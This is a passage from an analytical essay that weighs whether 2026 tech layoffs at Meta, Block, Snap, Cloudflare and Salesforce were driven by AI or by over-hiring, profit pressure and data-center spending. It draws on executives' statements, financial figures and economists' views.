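Patel had asked whether companies were relabeling ordinary layoffs as AI layoffs. Imas replied that if people came to believe that any company not laying off staff must be behind on AI, companies might start cutting jobs to avoid that impression, even if the cuts left them worse off. "That's super worrying," he said. He didn't say that this was already happening, and he thought there was no real evidence so far of mass white-collar job losses.

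Business Insider's *Google DeepMind Economist Warns of an AI ‘Cascade Effect’ on Jobs* (2026) reported Imas's comments accurately and described the imagined cuts as driven by FOMO, the fear of missing out. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told the outlet that Imas had spoken in a personal capacity, and pointed to Hassabis's earlier comments about AI making workers more productive. Because the article names both men, a reader could easily have confused them. IBTimes UK, which also mentions a fear of missing out, cites Jessica Stillman's Inc.com column about the remarks, so either outlet or an intermediate source may have made the mistake.

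IBTimes UK gives no source for the phrase "imitative behaviour" beyond "a recent Google I/O event", and the phrase doesn't appear in Business Insider's report. It resembles what Jeffrey Pfeffer, a Stanford business professor, said about an earlier wave of layoffs. The Week quotes him saying that technology companies copied one another in hiring "on the way up" and were now copying one another's layoffs. The phrase may have come from him, but nothing confirms this, and it is not known where it was first published in connection with Hassabis.

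The misattribution turns an economist's hypothetical into an accusation by the head of Google's AI unit. Without it, there is no good evidence that Hassabis has accused employers of using AI as an excuse. The idea of a cascade is still sensible. Roytburg (2026) raised it before Imas did, writing in March that the approach then under discussion at Meta could set off "a cascade of cuts".

### Manyika's version

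James Manyika, who studied automation at the McKinsey Global Institute before joining Google in 2022, reached a similar conclusion to Hassabis from labor economics. He told Platformer that he still expects, as he did at McKinsey, that some jobs will decline, others will grow, and a larger number will change.

His main reason is that jobs are bundles of tasks. The share of tasks that AI can do has risen quickly, and so has their length. He said that in 2017 a machine could reliably do tasks lasting perhaps a minute, and by May 2026 some lasting more than four hours. But he said AI could do at least 90% of the tasks in fewer than 10% of occupations. Many tasks depend on one another, so the slowest one limits how quickly the whole job gets done.

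This is a good reply to people who predict the end of office work, but a weaker one to the layoffs. An employer can cut staff without automating a whole occupation. If AI does half the tasks of ten people, and the company wants no more output than before, five people may be enough.

Manyika's second point addresses that difficulty, at least for programmers. He said that people want far more software than anyone has yet built, and that demand for software developers was rising. But where the economy needs only a limited amount of something, he expects a harsher trade-off between jobs lost and jobs gained. His position is therefore narrower than Hassabis's second step, which seems to assume that any company can find more to do.

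When asked about forecasts from Suleyman and Amodei, Manyika offered a bet. He said people had predicted two years earlier that half of all jobs would disappear within two years, and "two years is up". This was a little unfair to Amodei, whose well-known warning was only a year old and concerned entry-level white-collar jobs. Manyika also said that job loss doesn't keep him awake at night "for the next decade", a rather confident forecast given that his colleague Hassabis had just complained about other people's certainty.

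He does worry about how workers will get through the change. He recalled that the United States lost something like 4 million jobs to competition from China, which was a modest number for the whole economy, but for the people and towns affected "it was everything". He thinks governments did far too little for them and wants more training and better support for people who have to change jobs. On this view, a company that keeps its engineers also spares them a job change that public policy handles badly.

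### Google's interest in the argument

Google sells AI models and coding tools, so it benefits if people are calm about jobs. When Casey Newton raised this conflict of interest with Manyika, he said he hears the AI researcher and the labor economist in his head more than the Google executive, which no outsider can check. Newton also mentioned a report that about seven in ten Americans opposed building data centers in their communities, and Google needs to build many of them.

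But Google also has an interest in the opposite message. It sells coding agents, so it would like customers to believe that the agents will save them money, most obviously on salaries. The $1,000 operating system advertised that saving. Google's interests are therefore a reason to check Hassabis's premises independently, but we can't tell from them whether the premises are false.

### Companies without Alphabet's money

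A more serious objection is that few companies resemble Alphabet. Hassabis told Fortune that one benefit of belonging to Google was having the resources and time to pursue deep scientific problems. Semafor lists video generation, music and biotechnology among the things Google is working on besides text models and code. His claim of "a million ideas" is believable from someone in that position. But a regional insurer whose programmers maintain a claims system may have only a few improvements to make, and no money for a decade of drug development.

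Smaller companies can still run short of engineers. Newton said the chief executives of Box, which sells online file storage, and Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had told him they didn't have nearly enough. But both companies sell software, so their shortages are poor evidence about insurers.

IBTimes UK gives an example from outside engineering. At IBM, a chatbot now takes many of the employee questions that junior personnel staff used to answer, and the company moved staff from that work into jobs where they work alongside the chatbot and help to train it. Nickle LaMoreaux, IBM's head of human resources, urged other managers to ask, "What growth can AI drive?" The example shows that an employer can find other work for people in a routine job, but it doesn't show how many of them IBM kept.

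This objection does little to defend Meta and Amazon, because they are among the few companies with money and ambitions on Alphabet's scale. If Hassabis's advice applies to any company, it applies to them. Their best reply would be that they are doing more. Meta moved thousands of people into AI work in the week of its layoffs, and Amazon spoke of shifting resources to its biggest bets. Hassabis would then have to show that the people they dismissed could have contributed to the new work, which is likely for many engineers but less likely for staff such as recruiters.

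### Google's own staffing

Google also announced about 12,000 job cuts in January 2023. In 2025 it offered voluntary buyouts in several units, including the one responsible for Search, and laid off hundreds of people in the unit that makes Android and Pixel phones.

Yet Alphabet's reported headcount grew from about 183,000 at the end of 2024 to about 190,000 in September 2025. This is roughly what one would expect from a company that trims some teams while expanding others, and it fits Hassabis's advice better than a shrinking total would. But the totals include salespeople and managers as well as engineers, and the latest one predates his interview by eight months, so they don't establish whether Google took the advice in 2026.

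Newton asked Manyika which jobs Google had lost, created and changed since 2022. Manyika talked about how developers' work was changing and how much software remains to be built. He gave no numbers for jobs lost or created, though they would have been his most persuasive evidence.

Keeping the staff doesn't guarantee that a company will get more done. In August 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) described trouble at Google DeepMind, where Hassabis had hoped for "free engineers". Nothing suggests that AI tools caused the burnout, but a unit with missed deadlines and worn-out staff probably needs some of the time that AI saves just to finish its existing projects.

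## The argument that AI is an excuse for cuts made for other reasons

Hassabis addressed his advice to companies that replace engineers with AI. Critics who complain of AI washing doubt that many companies have done so. Their case is strong against employers who imply that AI already does the work, but weaker against Meta, which told its staff it was cutting jobs partly to offset its investments.

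### The case for AI washing

In May 2026, Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told the Singapore broadcaster CNA that many chief executives who connect AI to job losses were telling a story that was "just too lazy". He said some of them were linking layoffs to AI "to sound smart", according to *CEOs Are Blaming AI for Layoffs* (Shibu, 2026).

Huang's main argument, quoted in Open Magazine's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Slams ‘Lazy’ AI Job Loss Narrative*, was that companies could not have been laying people off because of AI two years ago if it "became productive and useful only six months ago". This is a good reason not to blame AI for job cuts in 2024. But six months before the interview was November 2025, so by Huang's own dating AI was already useful when Meta laid off 8,000 people in May 2026. To dismiss AI as a cause of those cuts, he would have to show that six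 months was too short for a company to hand the work over to AI.

Cappelli, the Wharton professor, gives reason to think it is usually too short. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Wharton's great contrarian says AI isn't an easy excuse to cut jobs*, that the key thing about adopting AI "is just how much work is involved in doing it". If he is right, a company that has really replaced people with AI should be able to point to the long and expensive project that made it possible.

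Cappelli also advised people to read past headlines attributing layoffs to AI. He said the companies themselves had written something like "We expect that AI will cover this work". He told Fortune (2026) in January, "Hadn't done it. They're just hoping." He added that companies make the claim because "that's what they think investors want to hear".

Cappelli makes two accusations, and only the one about investors is AI washing. A manager who lays people off because they sincerely hope AI will do the work may be making a bad mistake, but AI is still the real reason for the layoffs. Meta's internal plan to shrink many teams by 60% looks more like sincere hope than pretense, since Meta did not write it for investors.

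Sam Altman of OpenAI is a more surprising source for this argument, because his company sells AI. In February 2026 he told CNBC-TV18, an Indian television channel, that some people were "blaming AI for layoffs that they would otherwise do". In the same sentence, he said there was also "some real displacement by AI of different kinds of jobs", and that he didn't know the exact percentage (Fortune, 2026). He expected real displacement to grow, according to Capacity (2026). His remarks support the claim that AI washing happens, but not the stronger claim that it explains most layoffs attributed to AI.

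The consulting firm Oxford Economics made the economists' version of this argument in *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* (2026), published on January 7. It concluded that employers "don't appear to be replacing workers with AI on a significant scale". More of them were blaming AI for job losses, but they still cited traditional causes far more often. As quoted by Allwork.Space, the firm suspected that some companies were trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story" when the real cause was something like past over-hiring. Fabian Stephany of the Oxford Internet Institute had told CNBC a few months earlier that he was "really sceptical" that the layoffs at the time came from true efficiency gains, according to Resultsense's *Companies Blame AI for Job Cuts* (2025).

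"Suspect" is the right word, because employers' stated reasons can't show whether those reasons are honest. The briefing is also nearly a year old. By August 2026, employers had blamed AI for about 112,000 job cuts that year, according to The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts?* (2026). That is roughly twice the total for 2025. The rise could mean that AI is replacing more workers or that employers are using it as an excuse more often.

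The critics could make their case by showing that other causes alone can account for the layoffs, even if AI is useful.

### Hiring during the pandemic

When people began to shop, work and meet online in 2020, technology companies hired quickly to meet the demand. Some of that demand later went away, leaving them with more staff than they needed. Managers often put off layoffs because the process is unpleasant and growth might return. When profitable companies eventually dismiss large numbers of office workers, it looks from outside much like replacement by AI. The Oxford Economics study named weak demand and excessive hiring as causes that talk of AI can hide, according to ITPro's *Businesses aren't laying off staff because of AI*.

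Pandemic overhiring doesn't explain Meta's recent layoffs well, because its layoffs in 2022 and 2023 should have removed most of that surplus. Meta may well have hired too many people again when it resumed growing in 2024 and 2025.

Over-hiring is a more plausible explanation for Amazon's layoffs than for Meta's, although Amazon had also made large cuts by early 2023. Jassy blamed fast growth for Amazon's extra layers of management, so over-hiring and excess management are nearly the same explanation in its case.

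### Layers of management

A company can cut many jobs by giving each manager more people to supervise. Suppose a company has 625 staff who do the basic work, and every manager supervises five people. It needs 125 managers for the staff, 25 to manage those managers, five above them and one at the top, or 156 managers in all. If each manager supervises 25 people instead, the company needs only 26 managers. It has eliminated 130 of its 781 jobs, about a sixth, without automating anything.

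Employees at the bottom may get more done because fewer managers have to approve their decisions, or they may get less help and make more mistakes. Meta's experience with as many as 50 employees per manager suggests that a company can have too few managers.

Paul Osterman, an emeritus professor at MIT, doubts that the recent enthusiasm for small teams has much to do with AI. Companies have "been saying that for 20 years", he told Gadget Review in *Tech CEOs Are Using AI as the Perfect Scapegoat for Mass Layoffs*. This is a good reason not to assume that AI is what makes a company flatter. But something managers have said for 20 years can't explain why they acted on it in 2025 and 2026. Something else must account for the timing, and AI is one possibility.

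### Pressure on profits

Payroll is one of the few large costs that a company can reduce within months. The savings soon appear in its accounts, while the damage from losing good people may take years to appear and is hard to trace to the layoff. *There's a surprising culprit behind mass layoffs* (Estrada, 2023) reports Cappelli's view that American accounting rules worsen this by making employees look like an expense to cut, when companies should see them as an asset to protect.

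By contrast, a company records a data center as an asset and spreads the cost over the years it expects to use it. If it moves a billion dollars from wages to servers, its reported profit for the year will usually rise even though it has spent the same amount. A manager under pressure to show good profits while spending heavily on AI therefore has a reason to cut staff, whether or not AI can do their work.

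Meta and other large technology companies had already made heavy job cuts after the pandemic to improve their margins, according to Axios' *Meta shares sink on rising AI costs* (2025). Meta was still very profitable in the spring of 2026, but its managers could foresee pressure on profits. The company had told investors to expect more operating income that year than in 2025, despite much higher spending on infrastructure and technical staff.

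As expected, Meta's operating margin fell, to 31% in the second quarter and 20% in the third, when the company also spent slightly more cash than it brought in. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) attributes much of the third-quarter drop to a $9.89 billion charge for settling lawsuits over teenagers' mental health. Without that charge, the margin would have been about 35%. Meta reached the settlement in August, so it can't have been the reason for the layoffs in May.

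Companies can also save on wages by moving jobs to cheaper countries. Unions and experts in Australia say large companies there increasingly cite AI when they do this, according to Jose and Chen (2026), in *Australian companies face ‘AI washing’ claims after wave of job cuts, offshoring*. The airline Qantas announced 850 job cuts in what it presented as an AI-driven overhaul, with some office work going overseas. A union accused Qantas of "using AI to launder their cuts to Australian jobs", according to Duneja (2026), in *The AI layoff question*.

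Offshoring is easier to check than most of the other causes. If a person in another country now does the work, AI has not fully replaced the person who used to do it, though it may have made the move easier or reduced the number of people needed abroad. The Australian cases show how an employer can combine a real AI project with saving on wages, but they don't establish anything about Meta or Amazon.

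### The cost of data centers

Some companies openly cut jobs to pay for AI. When the software company Atlassian laid off about 1,600 people in March 2026, its chief executive wrote that the cuts were "to self-fund further investment in AI and enterprise sales", according to Shibu. Gale gave a similar but vaguer reason in the Meta memo. Anyone can check roughly how much money such a cut saves.

If each of the 8,000 people Meta dismissed cost it $400,000 a year, the company would save $3.2 billion a year. At the time of the memo, Meta's latest forecast for its 2026 capital expenditure was $115 billion to $135 billion, published in its January results (Meta, 2026). The saving would be about 2.6% of the midpoint, $125 billion.

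The assumed cost is close to the real one. In its annual statement to shareholders, Meta (2026) put the median employee's total compensation for 2025 at $388,200, including shares. The spending forecast has risen since January, and the latest range, from October, is $135 billion to $145 billion, according to Xinhua. The table updates the calculation with these figures and adds other comparisons, using severance and depreciation figures from the second-quarter results of Meta (2026). Depreciation is the part of a long-lived asset's cost that a company deducts from its profit in a given period.

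| Saving | Amount | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year's pay for 8,000 people at an assumed $400,000 | $3.2 billion | $125 billion, midpoint of the January forecast | 2.6% |
| A year's pay for 8,000 people at the median of $388,200 | $3.1 billion | $140 billion, midpoint of the October forecast | 2.2% |
| The same, plus pay for the 6,000 vacancies Meta closed | $5.4 billion | $140 billion | 3.9% |
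| Pay for 8,000 people from July to December 2026, minus $1.18 billion in severance | $0.4 billion | $140 billion | 0.3% |
| Half a year's pay for 8,000 people | $1.6 billion | $4.1 billion, the rise in depreciation between the first halves of 2025 and 2026 | 38% |

These figures are rough. Meta's average pay is probably higher than its median because of a few enormous pay packages. The people who lost their jobs may have earned more or less than the median, and the company also saves on things like payroll taxes and office space. But even at $600,000 each, the saving would be only 3.4% of $140 billion.

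The layoffs therefore cannot have paid for much of the data centers. Even if Meta had dismissed its entire staff at the end of 2025, saving a year of median pay for each employee would have covered less than a quarter of the planned spending. About a week after Gale's memo, Meta (2026) raised the midpoint of its spending forecast by $10 billion, more than the layoffs would save in three years. The layoffs saved very little in 2026 after severance, because all 8,000 people still counted as employees at the end of June.

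Meta found far larger sums by halting share buybacks and borrowing. It spent nothing on buybacks in the first half of 2026, compared with $22.9 billion in the first half of 2025, and it borrowed $24.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Gerut (2026), in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, reports that by the third quarter Meta's capital expenditure was nearly double that of a year before.

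But "offsetting" makes more sense for annual profit. Meta deducts wages from profit immediately but the cost of data centers only gradually, so half a year of saved pay equals more than a third of the recent rise in depreciation. That proportion will shrink as more of the new data centers come into use. Still, a finance department trying to keep operating income above the previous year's would have good reason to want an extra $3 billion a year.

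Meta's AI spending also includes staff pay, and the company laid off some employees while paying others much more. In January it listed employee compensation as the second-largest source of growth in its 2026 expenses, and attributed this to technical hires, especially in AI. The cost of paying staff in shares rose by $4.7 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, which is more than a full year's pay for the 8,000 employees it laid off.

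Given these sums, Gale's explanation is believable but incomplete. Meta could have built the same data centers without laying anyone off, so managers who chose layoffs for such a small saving probably had other reasons too, such as the belief that smaller teams work better.

### Why a company might name AI

Cappelli's suspicion about investors has some support. Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab, an economic policy research center, thinks that blaming AI lets a company avoid telling investors that it has struggled with tariffs, falling immigration and other policy uncertainty, according to Allwork.Space. In August 2026, President Trump's science and technology adviser claimed that some companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, according to Walla's *הבית הלבן מאשים* (2026). He said they do so because the explanation is better received in the media and may help the share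 price. As a White House official, he is unlikely to agree with Gimbel that companies are hiding trouble caused by the administration's tariffs.

The evidence on share prices is thin. Cappelli told Fortune about research on "phantom layoffs", which companies announced because the stock market usually rewarded news of job cuts, but never carried out. He said share prices stopped rising on such news a few decades ago, once investors realized what companies were doing. That research concerned layoffs in general, so it doesn't show whether investors react differently when a company mentions AI. A proper study would compare companies that blamed AI with similar companies that cut as large a share of their staff without mentioning it. It would also have to separate the effect of the layoffs from that of other news, since companies often announce job cuts and financial results close together.

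Investors don't welcome everything about AI, either. Meta's shares fell in October 2025 when it warned of higher AI costs, according to Axios. A company in that position gains more by showing it can control spending than by boasting about what its AI can do. Gale's reference to offsetting investments would have appealed to those investors, although she was writing to employees.

Managers may care about their reputations as much as the share price, and blaming AI lets them avoid admitting a mistake. Osterman called AI "a perfect excuse to justify big layoffs" for roughly this reason. A chief executive who sees rivals praised for becoming "AI-first" may also want to look equally modern. Imas raised a similar worry about imitation.

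Companies that sell AI have a further motive to credit AI for job cuts, because using their own agents helps advertise them. Salesforce, which sells AI agents to businesses, cut 4,000 customer support jobs and claimed that AI was handling half of the workload, according to Resultsense. Meta has similar ambitions. In its July results, Zuckerberg wrote that AI was "opening the door to entirely new enterprise opportunities", and its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, has described a future where agents "primarily do the work", according to Shibu.

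But this motive can't be decisive, because Amazon also sells AI to businesses and did not present its job cuts as proof that its products work.

### Why it might prefer not to

Blaming AI can provoke a worse reaction than the layoff alone would. Qantas's union accused the airline of dishonesty as well as of cutting jobs. Employees who stay may also stop cooperating, since few people want to help introduce a tool they expect to replace them. And a company that says AI now does the work is much easier to prove wrong than one that blames "culture". It will look foolish if it hires people for the same jobs a year later or its service gets noticeably worse.

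By late summer 2026, some executives seemed to have decided that attributing layoffs to AI was more trouble than it was worth. Quasa's *CEOs Distance AI From Layoffs as Cited Cuts Persist* (2026) describes an Axios review of recent statements about staffing. The chief executives of Etsy and Patreon and Microsoft's head of personnel all denied that they were simply replacing workers with AI, but accepted that it was changing skills or the way people work. Microsoft is another large seller of AI, so its denial also counts against the idea that such companies always want to advertise that AI can replace workers.

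These denials may be honest. But if admitting to replacing workers with AI becomes embarrassing, some companies will start to hide it, and counts based on employers' stated reasons will miss real cases as well as include false ones.

The AI industry also has a reason to discourage talk of job losses. Huang told CNA that "we're scaring people, and that's irresponsible", and urged leaders to tell a more optimistic story. Nvidia's data center business brought in $75.2 billion of the company's $81.6 billion revenue in the quarter it reported that month (Fortune, 2026), so a public backlash against AI could cost it a lot. Huang's argument about dates doesn't depend on his motives, but his general reassurance that AI isn't eliminating jobs deserves the same suspicion as the claims he was criticizing.

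### Whether paying for AI counts as a cut caused by AI

Altman's phrase "layoffs that they would otherwise do" suggests that a company is AI washing if it blames AI for job cuts it would have made even without the AI boom.

By this test, a layoff that really helps pay for data centers is a result of AI. Without AI, Meta would not be planning to spend $140 billion in a year, so it would not have that spending to offset. This is the best reply to TechTarget's *Stop blaming AI for layoffs* (2026), an opinion article that calls AI a convenient excuse for layoffs driven partly by the need to fund AI infrastructure.

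However, the layoffs save so little compared with what Meta spends on data centers that it is hard to argue the spending forced them. The spending gave managers a reason to save money, and they chose to do it by cutting staff. Critics can fairly object if Meta presents that choice as an inevitable result of the technology.

Most large layoffs probably have several causes. A company might have hired 1,000 more people than it needed in 2024 and kept them until its AI bills arrived in 2026. Over-hiring would then explain the size of the layoff, and AI its timing. It would be pointless to ask which was the real cause, because the company would not have cut that many jobs at that time without both.

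It would be more useful to ask an employer how many jobs it cut for each reason. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports similar advice from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas and the labor-data company Lightcast, which think an employer's plan should name the work AI changes. The answer matters to the people dismissed because an engineer whose work AI can now do may face the same problem at the next company, while one who lost a job to help pay for chips still has skills that other employers need.

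## The argument that AI really does reduce the staff a company needs

Even Altman, who thinks some employers use AI as an excuse, said there was "some real displacement". In 2026, chief executives Jack Dorsey of Block, Evan Spiegel of Snap and Matthew Prince of Cloudflare each dismissed a large share of their staff and gave AI as a reason. Marc Benioff of Salesforce attributed cuts at his own company to AI but accused other leaders of using it as an excuse.

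They argue that if a small team with AI can do what a large team used to do, a company that keeps the large team is paying for labor it doesn't need, and that competitors that cut sooner will have lower costs and make decisions faster. Hassabis would answer that the spare people should start new projects. Prince, who has explained his thinking in the most detail, accepts that answer for engineers but not for much of the rest of a company.

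### Block

On February 26, 2026, Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, said it would lay off more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 employees. "Intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company," Dorsey told shareholders in a letter quoted by Kurtenbach (2026). He wrote on X that Block was "already seeing" the benefit of using such tools in "smaller and flatter teams". He also predicted that most companies would follow within a year, according to Fortune (2026).

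Dorsey talked about tools and team sizes but said little about which work AI had taken over. Mason reports in *Jack Dorsey’s Block slashes nearly half its staff in AI bet* that Block had built its own AI tool, Goose, to run more efficiently. SiliconANGLE (2026) linked the smaller teams to the growing use of AI in product development. Neither detail shows how much of the work of 4,000 people AI could do.

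Dorsey said in April that the tipping point for his decision came in December 2025, and that he then worked out the "minimal number of people" Block needed (Burleigh, 2026). This differs from identifying the jobs AI can do and cutting them. A manager who asks how few people could run a company will find any surplus staff, with or without AI.

Block probably had plenty of excess staff. Parameter, a financial news site, puts Block's headcount at about 3,835 in 2019 and about 13,000 at its peak in 2023. Block had shed about 3,000 people before February, and with just under 6,000 left, it is still about 50% larger than before the pandemic. The day after the announcement, Dorsey acknowledged that Block had over-hired, but he said that blaming the layoffs on that alone "misses all the complexity" (Spirlet, 2026, *Jack Dorsey says Block overhired during COVID*).

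Block was also cutting staff before Dorsey credited AI with the larger cut. It had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged, and in early February it was warning hundreds of employees that they might lose their jobs in annual performance reviews. *Dorsey's Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) described that effort less than three weeks before the cut grew to about 40%. Over-hiring can explain why Block had people to spare, but not why Dorsey suddenly wanted to cut four times as many. AI may well be the reason, although if he really decided in December, he may have had the larger number in mind all along.

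### Snap

Snap, the owner of Snapchat, announced on April 15 that it would cut about 1,000 jobs, or 16% of its workforce, and leave another 300 positions unfilled. Its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told staff that AI lets teams "reduce repetitive work, increase velocity" and serve users and advertisers better. According to Net Influencer's *Snap Cuts 1,000 Jobs, 16% of Workforce*, he cited small teams that had got good results with AI on the subscription service Snapchat+, the advertising platform, and the infrastructure for Snap Lite, a lighter version of the app.

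Spiegel's examples are more specific than anything Dorsey offered. They show that some small teams did well, but they don't establish that AI had taken over the work of the 1,000 people who left. The product and partnerships teams lost the most jobs, according to The Next Web (2026), and none of the examples obviously covers partnerships.

Snap also had an unusually clear financial motive. In its regulatory filing, quoted by Fortune (2026), it said the cuts would "accelerate our path toward net-income profitability", a goal it had missed for more than a decade. Spiegel expected the changes to cut annual costs by more than $500 million, according to TheWrap's *Snap to Lay Off 1,000 Employees* (2026). Snap put severance and related costs at up to $130 million, which the savings would cover in about three months.

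The Next Web also reports that Irenic Capital Management, an activist investor (one that campaigns for changes at companies whose shares it owns), had publicly recommended eliminating about 1,000 roles. Spiegel cut almost exactly that number. AI may have made him more willing to agree, but the match suggests that the investor's campaign strongly influenced the size of the cut.

### Cloudflare

Cloudflare runs a network that speeds up websites and protects them from attack. On May 7 it dismissed more than 1,100 people, about 20% of its staff, the same day it reported revenue growth of 34%. *Building for the future*, Prince and Zatlyn's email to employees, said the cuts were "not a cost-cutting exercise". It said Cloudflare's use of AI had risen by more than 600% in three months and that the company had to redesign itself to suit.

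Prince told investors that the tipping point had come in November 2025, when some employees became "2, 10, even 100 times more productive", according to the transcript of Cloudflare's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Almost everyone in research and development used AI coding tools, and AI agents reviewed every change those employees made to the company's working software. Prince argued that Cloudflare would no longer need many of the people who supported its engineers and salespeople.

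That argument has a gap. If an engineer writes ten times as much code, the company doesn't necessarily need fewer lawyers or accountants, and it might need more.

Prince filled much of the gap two weeks later in an opinion article for the Wall Street Journal, which HR Reporter's *‘Who did I decide to replace with AI?’* describes in detail. Using a scheme from Peter Drucker's 1954 book *The Practice of Management*, he divided his staff into "builders", who make the product, "sellers", and "measurers". Measurers include middle managers and people in finance, legal, compliance, internal audit and operations. He wrote that they made up the "vast majority" of the people he dismissed, because AI could now do their work more precisely and consistently than even strong employees.

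He gave several examples. Internal auditors used to check a few areas of risk each quarter, but Cloudflare was moving to a system in which AI checks every risk continuously. The company had automated more of its finance work and was closing its books faster. It had merged its operations staff into one group, which relied on AI for specialist knowledge. Each remaining manager supervised more people and used AI to help evaluate them.

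The audit example is the best evidence in any of these executives' accounts, because it specifies a task, who used to do it and how AI does it differently. The example about managers is weaker, since a company can assign more people to each manager without using AI. The category is also very broad, since it includes nearly everyone who neither builds nor sells. Prince put much of the marketing department in it too.

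In *Cloudflare posted record revenue, then cut 20% of its workforce*, Angelo (2026) mentions an Anthropic study that complicates the scheme further. It found that AI could in theory do most of the tasks in finance, law and management, but also most of those done by engineers and sales representatives. If so, the builders are protected because Cloudflare can sell more of what they make, while it has little use for ten times as many audits.

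On engineers, Prince sounds much like Hassabis. In an article published on May 20, the day after Google I/O opened, he wrote that if AI makes an engineer ten times as productive, "I'm going to hire as many as I can find." The Stack quotes him saying that the layoffs affected "very few engineers". The "lack of imagination" charge therefore mostly doesn't apply to Cloudflare, even though it cut twice as large a share of its staff as Meta did.

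Prince also told investors he would guess that Cloudflare will have more employees in 2027 than at any point in 2026. If he is right, AI will have changed the kind of staff Cloudflare needs more than the number, and the company will be a poor example of one that needs less staff. If his account of the dismissed employees' work is accurate, they would still have lost their jobs to AI.

Cloudflare has since emphasized hiring. In October, its *One year later* (2026) reported that more than 750 interns and other early-career staff had worked on products across 48 teams, and presented them as proof that AI "amplifies human potential, rather than replacing it". This contrasts with what its chief executive had written five months earlier, that AI was "coming for measurers". HR Reporter wrote in May that Cloudflare hired 1,111 interns for the summer, but Cloudflare's own post gives that number as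 its goal.

### What a growing company's layoffs can prove

Falling demand, the usual reason for layoffs, can't explain the cuts at Cloudflare or Block, and AI is an obvious candidate. Prince wrote that Cloudflare could find no earlier case of an American public company growing by more than 30% and cutting more than 20% of its staff. A company whose workload grows by 30% in a year while its staff shrinks by 20% has to get about 63% more work from each person.

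Cloudflare is growing fast, but under standard accounting rules it had an operating loss of $62 million in the first quarter, and its gross margin fell from 75.9% to 71.2% in a year, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare CEO Prince says builders and sellers are safe*. The $73.1 million operating profit that Prince reported is an adjusted figure that leaves out certain costs, such as pay in shares. The same article cites Morningstar's view that Cloudflare is replacing salary costs with higher infrastructure costs. This makes the cut look a little like Meta's, despite what Prince and Zatlyn told their staff.

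Cloudflare had $4.2 billion in cash and securities and took in more cash than it spent, so the loss was hardly an emergency. In the third quarter, after the layoffs, its revenue grew by 39%, as MarketWatch's *Cloudflare's stock mounts a big comeback after fastest sales surge* (2026) reported, but it still made a net loss of $34.1 million, according to dpa-AFX's *Cloudflare Q3 Loss Widens* (2026).

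A company can also grow quickly and still employ people it could do without. Cloudflare went from 3,682 employees at the end of 2023 to 5,156 two years later, and The Decoder notes that the company had admitted that such rapid growth was straining its management. After the layoffs it still had about a fifth more people than at the end of 2023. Angelo reports that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said "essentially, every large company is overstaffed" and that AI now gives them a "silver bullet excuse". Andreessen also said that many are overstaffed by 75%, which sounds like a guess.

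Block is a better example of a company without money trouble. SiliconANGLE reported that its gross profit in the last quarter of 2025 was $2.87 billion, up 24% on the year before. But executives also answer to shareholders, and Block's shareholders had been disappointed for some time. Its shares rose more than 20% before the market opened on the day after the announcement, and Snap's rose about 8% after its own. That fits Cappelli's suspicion that companies say what investors want to hear. But blaming AI just to lift the share price would have been risky, since Cloudflare's shares fell about 19% in late trading after its announcement, perhaps because it also forecast slower growth.

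The dates partly support the executives. Dorsey put the turning point in December 2025 and Prince put it in November. Huang, who was arguing against them, also said AI became useful in about November. Three people with different interests are unlikely to have picked the same few weeks by chance, so the tools probably did change then. But Cappelli's objection about speed still applies, because Dorsey cut about 40% of his staff within three months of his turning point, which left very little time to rebuild the work around AI.

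### Benioff on his own layoffs and other people's

Salesforce sells customer-management software and AI agents that answer customers' questions. In July 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, told Fortune (2025) that he kept asking other chief executives "what AI are they using for these big layoffs?" He thought AI helped people with their work but wasn't sure it replaced them. Within months, Salesforce had cut 4,000 customer support jobs and attributed the cuts to AI.

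Salesforce again credited AI for nearly 1,000 job cuts in early 2026, according to CXM's *Marc Benioff Accuses CEOs of Using AI as a Scapegoat*. Yet by March its CEO, Marc Benioff, was dismissing claims that mass layoffs of office workers were happening (Semjonova, 2026, *Marc Benioff Dismisses AI Layoff Fears*). In April he said on Matt Berman's show *The Future Live* that it was too easy to make AI "the scapegoat" and that "for some CEOs, it's the lazy way out" (Business Today, 2026).

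These statements are compatible, though they look hypocritical. Benioff said "some CEOs", and CXM quotes him warning that "you cannot bucket all these companies together". He can believe that AI did the work at Salesforce while other companies were covering for excessive spending or poor planning. But any chief executive could make the same exception for his own company, and it is especially convenient for Benioff, whose company sells AI agents.

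So his opinion of other companies shouldn't count for much either way, and the Salesforce cuts need their own evidence. A company could at least check the claim about support jobs by counting how many support cases AI closes without human help. No similar count could test Dorsey's statement that AI has changed what it means to run a company.

Salesforce's hiring is also mixed evidence for this argument. The company kept its hiring of engineers flat because AI made them more efficient, but it enlarged its sales force by 20%, according to LatestLY's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff Rejects ‘AI Scapegoat’ Narrative Amid Silicon Valley Layoffs*. In April, Benioff announced plans to hire 1,000 new graduates, as Angelo (2026) reported in *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says AI won’t kill entry-level jobs*. A month later, sales was the only department he described as still hiring, according to Fortune's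 *As AI slashes white-collar jobs, Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff* (2026).

Benioff and Prince agree about salespeople but not about engineers. Both say that AI makes engineers more productive. Prince concludes from this that he should hire as many as he can, while Benioff held hiring steady. Benioff's decision also illustrates how AI can reduce the staff a company needs without layoffs. Counts of job cuts don't include an engineer whom Salesforce would have hired in 2024 but didn't hire in 2026.

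### The forecasts

These decisions are based on a belief that AI will soon do much more. Jassy was more cautious than some others in his June 2025 memo, since he gave no number and expected the change to take a few years.

| Who | When | Forecast | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years | May 2026 to May 2030 |
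| Suleyman, Microsoft AI | February 2026 | AI will fully automate most office work within 12 to 18 months | February to August 2027 |
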